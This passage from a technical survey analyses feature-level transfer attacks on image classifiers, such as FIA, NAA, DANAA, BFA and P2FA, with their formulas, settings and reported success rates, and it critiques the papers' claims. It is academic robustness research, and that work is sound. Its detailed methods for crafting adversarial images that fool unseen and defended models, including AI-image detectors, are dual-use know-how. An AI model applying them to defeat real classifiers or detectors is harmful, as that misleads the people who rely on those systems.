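The attacker maximises each of the three losses. $L_1$ is plain distortion, $L_2$ uses the raw gradient, and $L_3$ is FIA with its sign reversed and a constant added. $L_3$ beat both others by a wide margin on every victim model. Since $L_2$ and $L_3$ share the frozen weights, the layer and the update rule, the gap between them is good evidence that averaging helps, and the most informative result in the paper. It doesn't show why averaging helps, because Wang and colleagues tried no other way of averaging.

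### Patches in place of pixels

Later attacks keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) object to dropping single pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the pixels around a dropped one still carry most of its information, and the surrogate-specific patterns survive. Dropping pixels also adds noise.

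The Random Patch Attack (RPA) divides the image into square patches, picks each patch with probability 0.3, and multiplies the pixels in the chosen patches by random factors between 0 and 1. The patch side varies among 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels from copy to copy. RPA averages gradients over 60 copies instead of FIA's 30, but is otherwise the same as FIA, including the choice of layers.

Zhang and colleagues report average gains over the best competing attack of 2.9 points on ordinary convolutional victims, 4.7 on adversarially trained ones and 4.6 on vision transformers. From Inception-v3 to VGG-16, the success rate was 75.3%, compared with 71.9% when they ran FIA. The largest gain they single out was 8.3 points, from ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2. Larger patches seem to account for at least part of the improvement, because alternating among all four patch sizes beat using single pixels alone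 in a test on one surrogate. The method also differs from FIA in its random factors and extra copies, and the paper doesn't test each of these changes separately against FIA.

### Momentum over the weights

FIA computes its weights once, although the image changes at every step. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, update them with the running total that MI-FGSM uses for pixel gradients:

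$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda \, \beta_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}, \qquad \beta_0 = 0$$

Here $G_t$ is the masked average of the feature gradients, computed on the current image $x_t$. At step $t$, the attack lowers $\sum_i \beta_{t+1,i} F_l(x')_i$. He and colleagues write $G_t$ as a gradient of the training loss, but with the signs in their algorithm, using that gradient would make the classifier more accurate. Using the gradient of the true-class logit instead, as FIA does, gives the intended attack.

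He and colleagues set $\lambda = 1.1$, so older gradients count for more than newer ones. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image is multiplied by $1.1^9 \approx 2.4$ and makes up about 15% of the total, while the newest makes up about 6%. The weights therefore change with the image but still depend most on the clean one. As $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 4, success rose and then fell, with the best values between 1.0 and 1.5. At $\lambda = 0$ the attack uses only the current weights, so including earlier gradients seems to help.

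The Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) drops 40% of the pixels at the first step and 10% afterwards. It averages the gradients from 30 copies of the image at each of the ten steps, so it computes 300 gradients for the weights, compared with FIA's 30.

| Surrogate | Gain over FIA, ordinary victims | Gain over FIA, adversarially trained victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
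| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| VGG-16 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

These are average gains in percentage points, and the averages for ordinary victims include the surrogate. The Inception-v3 row is hard to interpret because FMAA attacked an earlier layer of that network than Wang and colleagues chose for FIA. The layers are the same on the other three surrogates. The gain on VGG-16 is small partly because FIA already succeeded on about 96% of images. Some of the improvement could also come from FMAA averaging ten times as many masked copies, although FIA's own tests suggest the benefit of extra copies levels off.

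### Superpixels and a step in a shallow layer

*SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) replaces square patches with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The SLIC algorithm forms them by assigning each pixel to the nearest of many patch centres, based on both position and colour. A compactness setting controls how much colour counts. High values give nearly square patches, while low values give irregular patches that follow visible edges. The attack also varies patch size and compactness across copies.

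The other change is that the first of the ten steps attacks a shallow layer, usually the surrogate's first. The remaining nine attack the same middle layer as FIA and RPA. Without the shallow step, the method reduces to FIA if the patches are single pixels and to RPA if compactness is infinite.

The supplement to *SMP-Attack* compares all three. The table gives average success rates over the convolutional victims, about half of them defended, and over eleven vision transformers, three of them defended. The convolutional averages here exclude the surrogate, which the published averages include when it is one of the victims.

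| Surrogate | Victims | FIA | RPA | SMP-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 78.1 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Transformers | 41.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 92.3 | 93.0 | 95.7 |
| VGG-19 | Transformers | 57.4 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 58.7 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers | 31.3 | 35.2 | 40.2 |

SMP-Attack's success rates are 2.7 to 6.6 points higher than RPA's, and RPA's are 0.7 to 7.6 points higher than FIA's. The Inception-v3 rows are only a weak check on RPA's gain over FIA, because the success rates of both attacks on ordinary convolutional victim models match those reported by Zhang and colleagues to the decimal.

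Yang and colleagues credit both changes for the improvement. In their tests, irregular patches of varying size and shape beat square patches and single pixels, and adding the shallow step to FIA and RPA improved those attacks too. So part of the gain over RPA comes from the choice of layers, not from how the attack averages gradients. SMP-Attack's lead over newer attacks is also narrower than it looks in the table. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, another feature-level attack came within 0.1 points of it on the average across convolutional models. When each attack also used PIDIM, a competing attack did better on VGG-19, 96.6% to 95.8%.

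### Does masking isolate the object?

Wang and colleagues claim that the averaged gradients pick out the object across networks. Their direct evidence is a set of VGG-16 heat maps in which the averaged gradient looks cleaner than the raw one and concentrates on the object. This is weaker support than it looks, because averaging 30 noisy maps produces a smoother map whatever the noise means, and a few examples can't show how often the weights miss the object.

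Heat maps computed on finished adversarial images have another problem. They show the evidence for the true class, so they will change whenever an attack removes that evidence, whichever features it targeted. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which the network's attention on an FIA image still partly overlaps with its attention on the clean image, and they count this against FIA.

The argument also has a gap, because the random masks carry no information about where the object is. They destroy fine detail and preserve coarse structure, which a background can also have. If a surrogate uses grass as evidence for "sheep", the grass will survive the masking about as well as the sheep does. The weights on grass features may still transfer well, since other networks trained on the same photographs could use grass too. Masking may therefore find features that other networks share without isolating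 objects.

Luo et al. (2025) say that the masking and scaling in these attacks mainly change the semantic information in an image. Wang and colleagues say instead that pixel dropping changes the non-semantic details and preserves the rest. Both groups report good transfer results, which suggests that the results don't depend much on which description is true.

A simpler explanation doesn't involve objects. The linear estimate of the logit is accurate only near the clean activations, and a budget of 16 moves the activations far from there. Averaging gradients over damaged copies of the image gives a slope that holds roughly over a wider region, so it should be a better guide for a large perturbation. The drop in success at $p = 0.5$ fits this explanation as well as the object-based one, because gradients from badly damaged images give little information about the region the attack will reach.

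*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) offers some support for an explanation of FIA's gain that does not involve objects. The method adds random noise to the surrogate's hidden features during the attack, without masking any part of the image, and this also improves transfer. The paper attributes the improvement to more diverse gradients. It is therefore plausible that much of FIA's gain comes from varying the computation rather than from what the masks preserve, but a fair test would compute FIA's frozen weights both ways, with masks and with feature noise.

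Zhu and colleagues ran FIA on detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. These detectors probably rely more on subtle traces left by the generator than on the object shown. With a budget of 8 and one detector as the surrogate, FIA reduced the average accuracy of one unseen detector to 40.4%, compared with 51.7% for MI-FGSM. On the other four, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other. Two of those four were only about 60% accurate before any attack, so they had little accuracy to lose. The other two had more, but FIA did slightly worse on them than MI-FGSM. This result would be expected if masking suppresses the fine detail that detectors need, but it doesn't help decide between objects and backgrounds.

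Wang and colleagues do not report two experiments that could test whether averaging concentrates weight on the objects and whether that weight helps the attack transfer. The first would measure how much of the total weight falls inside hand-drawn outlines of the objects, for raw and averaged gradients, over many images. The second would compare how well the attack transfers with the weights outside the outlines set to zero and with the weights inside set to zero.

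## Neuron attribution as the measure of importance

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in an activation, so it can be a poor measure of how much of the class score depends on that activation. FIA's averaging over masked copies may reduce this error. Another group of attacks weights features by neuron attribution, an explanation method that assigns each hidden unit a share of the network's output.

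### Saturation and integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a gradient can miss an input's importance, using a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, yet lowering $x$ from 2 to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. This flattening of the output is called saturation. The gradient can also understate the importance of a feature that strongly supports the true class, because reducing the feature slightly may not change the score.

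Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline input $b$ to the real input $x$. For images the usual baseline is all black. The credit of pixel value $i$ for the output $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big( b + s\,(x - b) \big) \, ds$$

where $s$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the credit is 1, which is the full change in the output.

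This agreement holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = z(x) - z(b)$$

Each small step along the path from the black image to the input changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these products separately for each pixel, and each total is that pixel's credit. The credits add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the black image. For a class probability, this is usually close to the whole output, because the probability on a black image is usually close to zero. A logit may be far from zero on a black image, so its credits may not add up to the whole output.

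### The credit of a hidden unit

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden units and called the result conductance. As the image brightens from black to its real values, the activation $a_j$ of hidden unit $j$ changes, and so does the gradient $g_j$ of the output with respect to that activation. The unit's credit is

$$A_j = \int_0^1 g_j(s) \, \frac{d a_j}{d s} \, ds$$

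The integral multiplies each small change in the activation by the gradient at that point on the path. The credits of all the units in any layer again add up to $z(x) - z(b)$.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the credits on an Inception network by switching off feature maps one at a time and measuring the drop in the predicted class's score. On 100 images, the correlation between credit and drop was 0.79. The clean-image gradient times the activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they warn that switching off one map at a time is close to taking a gradient and so favours that measure. In a second test, they trained small classifiers on only the five highest-ranked feature maps. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy was 68.9% when they ranked the maps by credit and 56.9% when they ranked them by gradient times activation.

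They also tested the path average of the gradient alone, without the change in activation. Its correlation with the fall in score was only 0.49. The attack below uses this average as its weights.

### The Neuron Attribution-based Attack

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022; not the group behind the Random Patch Attack) used these credits in a transfer attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*. Calculating the credits directly requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the pixels, which they estimate would take nearly a million gradient computations for each point on the path.

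To avoid this, they assume that $g_j$, which depends on the upper layers, and $da_j/ds$, which depends on the lower layers, have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product is then the product of their averages:

$$A_j \approx \bar{g}_j \, \big( a_j(x) - a_j(b) \big), \qquad \bar{g}_j = \int_0^1 g_j(s) \, ds$$

The average of $da_j/ds$ is the total change in the activation, so computing it takes two forward passes. Each point on the path now needs only one backward pass, which gives $g_j$ for every unit in the layer at once.

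The saving doesn't actually depend on the assumption. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already shown that the exact credit is approximately a sum over $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on the path:

$$A_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} g_j(x_m) \, \big( a_j(x_m) - a_j(x_{m-1}) \big)$$

This also takes one backward pass per point and keeps the covariance. Its error shrinks as the number of points grows, while the error from assuming zero covariance remains.

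Zhang and colleagues give another reason for the assumption. A victim may resemble the surrogate in its lower layers but not its upper ones, so credits that depend on how the surrogate's two parts interact could overfit to the surrogate. They cite transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but they don't compare the attack with one that uses exact credits, so the assumption's effect on transfer is unclear.

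The attack runs as follows:

1. Create 30 copies of the clean image, with brightness rising in equal steps from 1/30 of the original to the full image.
2. Backpropagate the class score to layer $l$ for each copy and average the gradients. The result $\bar{g}$ stays fixed from here on.
3. At each attack step, compute each unit's credit for the current image $x'$, $A_j = \bar{g}_j (a_j(x') - a_j(b))$.
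4. Use MI-FGSM to minimise

$$\sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p(A_j) \; - \; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j)$$

The first sum covers the units that support the class, and minimising it reduces their support. The second covers the units that count against the class, and because it is subtracted, the attack strengthens them. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the second sum counts, and the functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasise large or small credits.

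### Where attribution and gradient weighting coincide

Zhang and colleagues found that $\gamma = 1$ and linear functions worked best. With those settings the two sums merge, and the objective becomes

$$\sum_j \bar{g}_j \, a_j(x') \; - \; \sum_j \bar{g}_j \, a_j(b)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $x'$, so the attack minimises a weighted sum of activations, exactly as FIA does. An attribution differs from a gradient by including the change in activation, but here that change only contributes a constant. Both attacks use fixed weights, which are gradients averaged over 30 copies of the image. FIA masks random pixels in each copy, while this attack fades the copies towards black.

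In the three-unit layer, the clean activations are (4, 4, 1) and the logit is $h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - h_3$. We can assume that all three activations are zero on a black image. The gradients are the same everywhere on the path, so the credits are 4 × 1 = 4, 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to the logit, 5. The total credit is 2 for candidate A and 3 for candidate B, which matches both their logits and their scores from gradient weighting. If the upper layers are linear, every way of averaging the gradient gives the same weights. The value of $\gamma$ could still matter, because at $\gamma = 0$ the attack ignores unit 3, and A and B tie at 4.

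So the two methods can differ only if the upper layers are non-linear. Suppose that unit 1 stops helping once it reaches 2:

$$z = \min(h_1, 2) + 0.5\,h_2 - h_3$$

The clean logit is now 3, and the clean-image gradients are (0, 0.5, −1). If the activations grow in proportion to the image's brightness, unit 1 is below 2 for the first half of the path, so its average gradient is 0.5. The credits are 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3. A new candidate D removes unit 1.

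| | Activations | True-class logit | Score with clean-image gradient | Score with path average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | (4, 4, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Candidate A | (2, 4, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate B | (4, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Candidate D | (0, 4, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the clean-image gradient, D gets the same score as the clean image, although it lowers the logit by 2. The path average scores D correctly, but it gives A the same score as B and D, even though half of A's improvement in score comes from lowering unit 1 from 4 to 2, which has no effect on the logit. The path average is therefore better for large changes and worse for small ones, and the pixel budget determines which kind the attacker can make.

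FIA's average falls between the two. If unit 1's activation shrank in proportion to the share of pixels that survive, masking 30% of the pixels would leave it at about 2.8, where it is still saturated and its weight is still zero. Fading the image to black is sure to bring the activation into the range where the unit matters. Zhang and colleagues criticise FIA for measuring gradients at the original input, where they saturate, but the criticism is only partly fair because FIA measures them on masked copies.

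The zero-covariance assumption can fail in the same layer. The exact credit of unit 1 is 2 however quickly the unit responds, because its activation starts at 0, and the gradient is 1 until the activation reaches 2 and 0 after that. If the activation rises steadily to 4 over the first quarter of the path and then stays there, it is below 2 for only an eighth of the path, so the average gradient is 0.125 and the approximate credit is 0.5. If the activation stays at 0 until the last quarter and then rises steadily to 4, the approximate credit is 3.5. In both cases the approximate credits no longer add up to the change in output. The assumption is exact for units 2 and 3, whose gradients don't vary along the path.

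This kind of error can arise in many ways in real networks. The gradient at a unit depends on which units above it are active, and that depends on the same brightening image that drives the unit. Units that respond while the class score is still rising would get too little credit, and units that respond after it has levelled off would get too much.

### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The table gives their success rates for each surrogate, averaged over three ordinary victim models and five adversarially trained ones.

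| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, ordinary | FIA, ordinary | NAA, ordinary | MI-FGSM, adv. trained | FIA, adv. trained | NAA, adv. trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 37.9 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 16.6 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 22.9 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 22.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 |

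NAA beats FIA on every pair of surrogate and victim, by an average of about 3 points on ordinary victims and 11 on adversarially trained ones. FIA had therefore already achieved most of NAA's improvement over MI-FGSM on ordinary victims.

They then combined each attack with PIDIM and tested it against seven further defences, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The average success rate was 57.9% for NAA, 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for MI-FGSM. NAA's gain over FIA was about 10 points against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, but only about 2 points against a network trained on PGD examples, where even MI-FGSM came within about 4 points of NAA.

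The ablations changed the number of path points, the weight $\gamma$ and the functions applied to the credits. Transfer improved with more points, and Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 to limit computation. Success peaked at $\gamma = 1$. They also tried every combination of logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential functions, and the linear pair did best. They conclude that positive and negative credits matter equally. With $\gamma = 1$ and linear functions, the objective reduces to a weighted sum of activations, so the ablations also show no benefit from the more elaborate loss.

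The remaining change is where the attack samples its gradients, and some evidence suggests that this may matter little for measuring importance. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues predicted how much the output would change when they reset the 10% of units with the largest activation changes. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 using exact credits and 457.3 using the one-point gradient times the activation change. They caution that the errors may not be this similar elsewhere, because the one-point gradient is vulnerable to saturation.

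### DANAA and the choice of path

Completeness holds for any smooth path between the same two endpoints, but the individual credits depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. If $x_1$ rises to 1 first and $x_2$ follows, the output changes only while $x_2$ is rising, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. They prefer the straight path because it is the only one that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. This is a reason to use it for explanations, but it has no bearing on whether attacks transfer.

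Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, replace the straight path with one that follows the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x z(x_t)) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma) \big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)$ is Gaussian noise. The attack sums the hidden-layer gradients along this path and uses the sums as weights. It makes the same zero-covariance assumption as NAA. The name stands for double adversarial neuron attribution attack.

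DANAA's path starts at the clean image and clipping keeps it within the pixel budget, so DANAA samples gradients in the region that the attack can reach. NAA samples them on the way to a black image, mostly far outside the budget. By completeness, DANAA's credits add up to the difference between the network's output at the end of the path and its output for the clean image, although Jin and colleagues write that they add up to approximately the output itself.

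The noise may matter more than the adversarial direction. The chosen settings were $\eta = 0.0025$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so if both are on the same scale, the noise in a typical step is a hundred times larger than the gradient term. The method would then mostly average gradients over noisy copies of the image. The gradient step seems to have some effect, because $\eta = 0.0025$ beat both 0.025 and 0.00025 against nearly all victim models. But Jin and colleagues tested noise levels only from 0.2 to 0.4, and they report no run without noise or without the gradient step.

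On the same surrogates and victims as NAA, DANAA's success rates averaged about 4 points higher than NAA's on ordinary victims and about 6 points higher on adversarially trained ones. The paper gives the second gain as 7.1 points, which is higher than the average from its table. The largest gain was 9 points, for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

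### Conflicting reruns

Later comparisons give conflicting results on whether NAA improves on FIA. *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* introduces another attack of this type and reruns both methods. The table gives the success rates of FIA, then NAA, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate in all three studies.

| Victim | Zhang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | *Diversity Attribution* |
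| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (surrogate) | 88.7, 93.0 | 78.8, 89.3 | 94.4, 85.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 81.6, 82.4 | 71.0, 79.5 | 85.2, 70.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 77.1, 78.0 | 68.2, 76.4 | 82.7, 66.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 63.8, 64.9 | 53.8, 60.3 | 63.2, 45.9 |

NAA is ahead by about 1 point on the three victims in the first study and by 6.5 to 8.5 points in the second, but 15 to 17 points behind in the third. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images and probably reflect differences in settings or code. Jin and colleagues also report 15.7% for the Feature Disruptive Attack from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, while Zhang and colleagues reported 83.9%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NAA is about level with FIA on average and DANAA is well above both.

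The attack in *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* splits the image into blocks, applies different random transformations to them, and averages the layer's gradients over the resulting copies, much as FIA does with masks. Despite its name, it doesn't use a path. Its average success rate on six ordinary networks, including the surrogate, was 91.8%, compared with 84.2% for FIA. The same experiments also compared the weights from different networks, using the output layer because it has the same size in every network. The cosine similarity between two networks was 0.08 to 0.12 for the new weights, slightly higher than the 0.08 to 0.10 for those of the Random Patch Attack. Both ranges are close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that either method isolates evidence that all the networks share.

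Path averaging can also improve transfer without using a hidden layer. MuMoDIG replaces the pixel gradient in MI-FGSM with integrated gradients along several paths from different baselines. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adversarial examples made with MuMoDIG on ResNet-50 fooled the Swin transformer 71.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for MI-FGSM.

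## Updating the weights and taking several steps in feature space

Most feature-level attacks, including FIA, NAA and the Intermediate Level Attack, fix a direction in the hidden layer before the final run. The direction reflects how the surrogate's upper layers respond near the activations where the attacker measured them, but the attack then changes those activations. A unit that supported the true class at the start may stop mattering halfway through, while the attack keeps changing pixels to alter it.

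Re-estimating the weights at every step, as FMAA does, can help. He and colleagues built adversarial examples on four networks at once and tested them on five adversarially trained networks. FMAA succeeded 95.9% of the time on average, compared with 89.3% for FIA, which keeps its weights fixed. An output-level attack that randomly resizes and pads the image reached 92.3%, better than FIA but worse than FMAA. FMAA's extra gradients may account for part of its lead.

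### The one-step argument

In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger criticism that existing feature-level attacks, however many times they change the pixels, are essentially equivalent to one step in feature space along the direction of feature importance. They conclude that repeatedly changing pixels is an inefficient way to disrupt features.

A short calculation shows why this is plausible. FIA minimises $\sum_i w_i a'_i$, where $a'$ are the altered activations. The gradient of this sum with respect to the activations is $w$, whatever the activations are. If the attacker could change the activations directly, in steps of size $\eta$, then $K$ steps would give

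$$a^{(K)} = a - \eta w - \eta w - \dots - \eta w = a - K \eta \, w$$

which is one step $K$ times as long. Recomputing the gradient inside the layer gives no new information.

The equivalence is more complicated in the real attack, which changes pixels rather than changing activations directly. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels at step $t$. A plain gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the pixels by $-\alpha J_t^\top w$ and the activations by about $-\alpha J_t J_t^\top w$. In general this is not parallel to $w$, and it varies from step to step because $J_t$ does. The third stage of ResNet-50 has 200,704 activations but only 150,528 pixel values to control them, so to first order there are many directions in which the attack can't move the activations. The sign operation and the clipping bend the path further, so the activations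 don't move in a straight line even though the objective is to move them in one direction.

The calculation also holds only if the objective is linear in the activations and the weights stay fixed. Not every feature-level attack meets these conditions.

| Attack | Linear in the activations | Direction fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate Level Attack, regression guide | Yes | Yes |
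| FIA, Random Patch Attack, NAA at its best settings | Yes | Yes |
| FMAA | Yes, within each step | No |
| Representation distortion | No | No |
| Perturbation decay | No | No |

The argument applies only to the first two rows, because the other attacks change direction as they proceed. The phrase "existing feature-level attacks" is therefore too broad, although the description fits FIA and most attacks modelled on it.

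Recomputing the weights between steps can lower the true-class logit further, as a variant of the three-unit layer shows. Let the surrogate's true-class logit be $z = \max(h_1, 3.5) + 0.5\,h_2 - h_3$, so that lowering unit 1 below 3.5 has no further effect. At the clean activations (4, 4, 1), the logit is 5 and the weights are (1, 0.5, −1). One step against these weights gives (3, 3.5, 2). A second step in the same direction gives (2, 3, 3) and a logit of 2. If the attacker recomputes the weights before the second step, they become (0, 0.5, −1), and a step of the same length gives about (3, 2.83, 3.34) and a logit of 1.57.

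The recomputed step is better on the surrogate but worse on the imagined victim from earlier, whose logit is $0.5\,h_1 + h_2 - 0.5\,h_3$. The victim's clean logit of 5.5 falls to 2.50 with fixed weights and to 2.66 with recomputed ones. Its logit still depends on unit 1 below 3.5, but the updated attack stops lowering that unit there because the surrogate's logit no longer depends on it. Weights that are more accurate for the surrogate can make the attack overfit to it more, which is the reason Zhu and colleagues gave for freezing them.

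### Pixel2Feature Attack

P2FA moves the optimisation into the hidden layer. It starts from the layer's activations, changes them several times under the guidance of feature importance, and then inverts the result, which means finding pixels that produce the changed activations. In symbols, a simple version of the first part is

$$a^{(k+1)} = a^{(k)} - \eta \, w\big(a^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

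where $w(a^{(k)})$ is the importance at the current activations. By the one-step argument, the repetition is only useful if the importance changes between steps.

Inversion is harder than the feature steps because most sets of activations don't correspond to any image within the pixel budget. The usual approach is to search for the closest match:

$$\min_{x'} \; \big\| F_l(x') - a^{(K)} \big\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

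This is the objective that Sabour and colleagues used, with a computed target in place of a guide image's activations. If $t = a^{(K)} - a$ is the change the attacker wants and $d$ is the feature discrepancy the image achieves, the objective expands to

$$\| d - t \|_2^2 = \| d \|_2^2 - 2\, t \cdot d + \| t \|_2^2$$

The last term is constant. When $t$ is much longer than any discrepancy the budget allows, the middle term dominates, and the search nearly maximises $t \cdot d$, which is the projection objective of the Intermediate Level Attack with $t$ as the guide. When $t$ is short, the first term stops the discrepancy from growing past the target. This wastes budget if, as Guo and colleagues found, longer discrepancies transfer better once the direction is good.

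With this kind of inversion, taking several steps in feature space gives a better guide, but the pixel search still needs one. While the target is fixed, the search moves towards a single point in the layer. To avoid this, the attacker would have to repeat the whole cycle, computing a new target from the activations of the current adversarial image.

The computation comes mainly from nesting one search inside another. Recomputing the importance at each feature step requires new gradients from the upper layers, and inverting the features requires many passes through the lower layers.

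### Black-box Feature-driven Attack

The Black-box Feature-driven Attack (BFA) keeps FIA's weighted sum but takes the weights from a different place. It comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, and three of its four authors later worked on P2FA. In place of FIA's masked copies, BFA uses the intermediate images $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that an I-FGSM run produces. If it averages them the way FIA does, the weights are

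$$\bar{w} \; \propto \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left. \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_l} \right|_{\,x_t}$$

The aim is to suppress "white-box" features, which matter only to the surrogate, and to strengthen "black-box" features, which other networks also use. This may work because I-FGSM overfits, so much of what it destroys is probably specific to the surrogate. Weights measured after that damage would depend more on the remaining evidence.

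The regression guide of *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* uses the same kind of images but adds up changes in the activations. BFA adds up gradients, which makes it closer to DANAA.

BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat supporting and opposing features differently. BFA has the highest average of the feature-level attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who attribute its lead to this distinction. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablation of NAA, where treating the two kinds equally worked best. The best balance could depend on the weights, but the benchmark runs each attack as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the weights.

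The extra computation is modest because I-FGSM already backpropagates through the chosen layer at every step, which produces the layer's gradient.

### Multi-Feature Attention Attack

The Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA), which Zheng, Ke and colleagues published in 2025, aggregates gradients recursively from deeper layers to shallower ones. It combines the resulting guidance maps into one map, called ensemble attention, and disturbs this map over the attack's iterations. The method is meant to use the deeper layers' stronger link to the class to choose which low-level features to disturb.

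Passing gradients down does not by itself create new information. Suppose $G_{k+1}$ is the gradient of the logit at layer $k+1$. The gradient of the weighted sum $\sum_j G_{k+1,j} F_{k+1,j}$ with respect to layer $k$, with $G_{k+1}$ held constant, is

$$\sum_j G_{k+1,j} \, \frac{\partial F_{k+1,j}}{\partial F_{k,i}} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_{k,i}}$$

This is the ordinary chain rule, so it gives the same gradient as a single backward pass. The recursion changes the result only if the attack averages or otherwise alters the maps on the way down to the shallow layers. If it averages over altered copies at each layer, the shallow weights become a product of averages, whereas FIA would average the products. NAA also replaces the average of products with a product of averages, by assuming zero covariance.

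*DMFP*, a related attack from 2025, combines feature maps at several scales with feature importance and adds "dynamic features", which incorporate gradient information to reduce overfitting. It reports improving on earlier attacks by 3.8% against normally trained models and 12.8% against defended ones.

### Gradient counts

The published settings of earlier attacks already differ widely in how much computation they use. The table counts gradient computations per image.

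| Attack | For the weights or guide | For the steps on the image | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| FIA, NAA | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Random Patch Attack | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Perturbation decay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| FMAA | 300 | 10 | 310 |

The counts overstate some of the differences in running time. FIA's masked copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them in parallel, while attack steps must run one after another. FIA's steps on the image also use only the layers up to the chosen one.

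### Success rates and running time

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran the three newer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using each attack's recommended settings. They also timed the attacks on 100 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, one image at a time on a V100 graphics processor. Their own attack searches the compressed image space of an image generator and competes with all three, so they had no obvious reason to favour one of the three over another.

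The success rates below are averages over the eight victims other than the surrogate, four transformers and four convolutional networks. GI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that first takes several large steps to build up momentum. ANDA is an output-level attack that estimates a distribution over perturbations.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate | Seconds per image |
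| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GI-FGSM | 46.2 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 0.53 |
| ANDA | 70.9 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 1.59 |
| MFAA | 63.4 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 1.80 |
| BFA | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.2 | 2.15 |
| Perturbation decay | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 4.89 |
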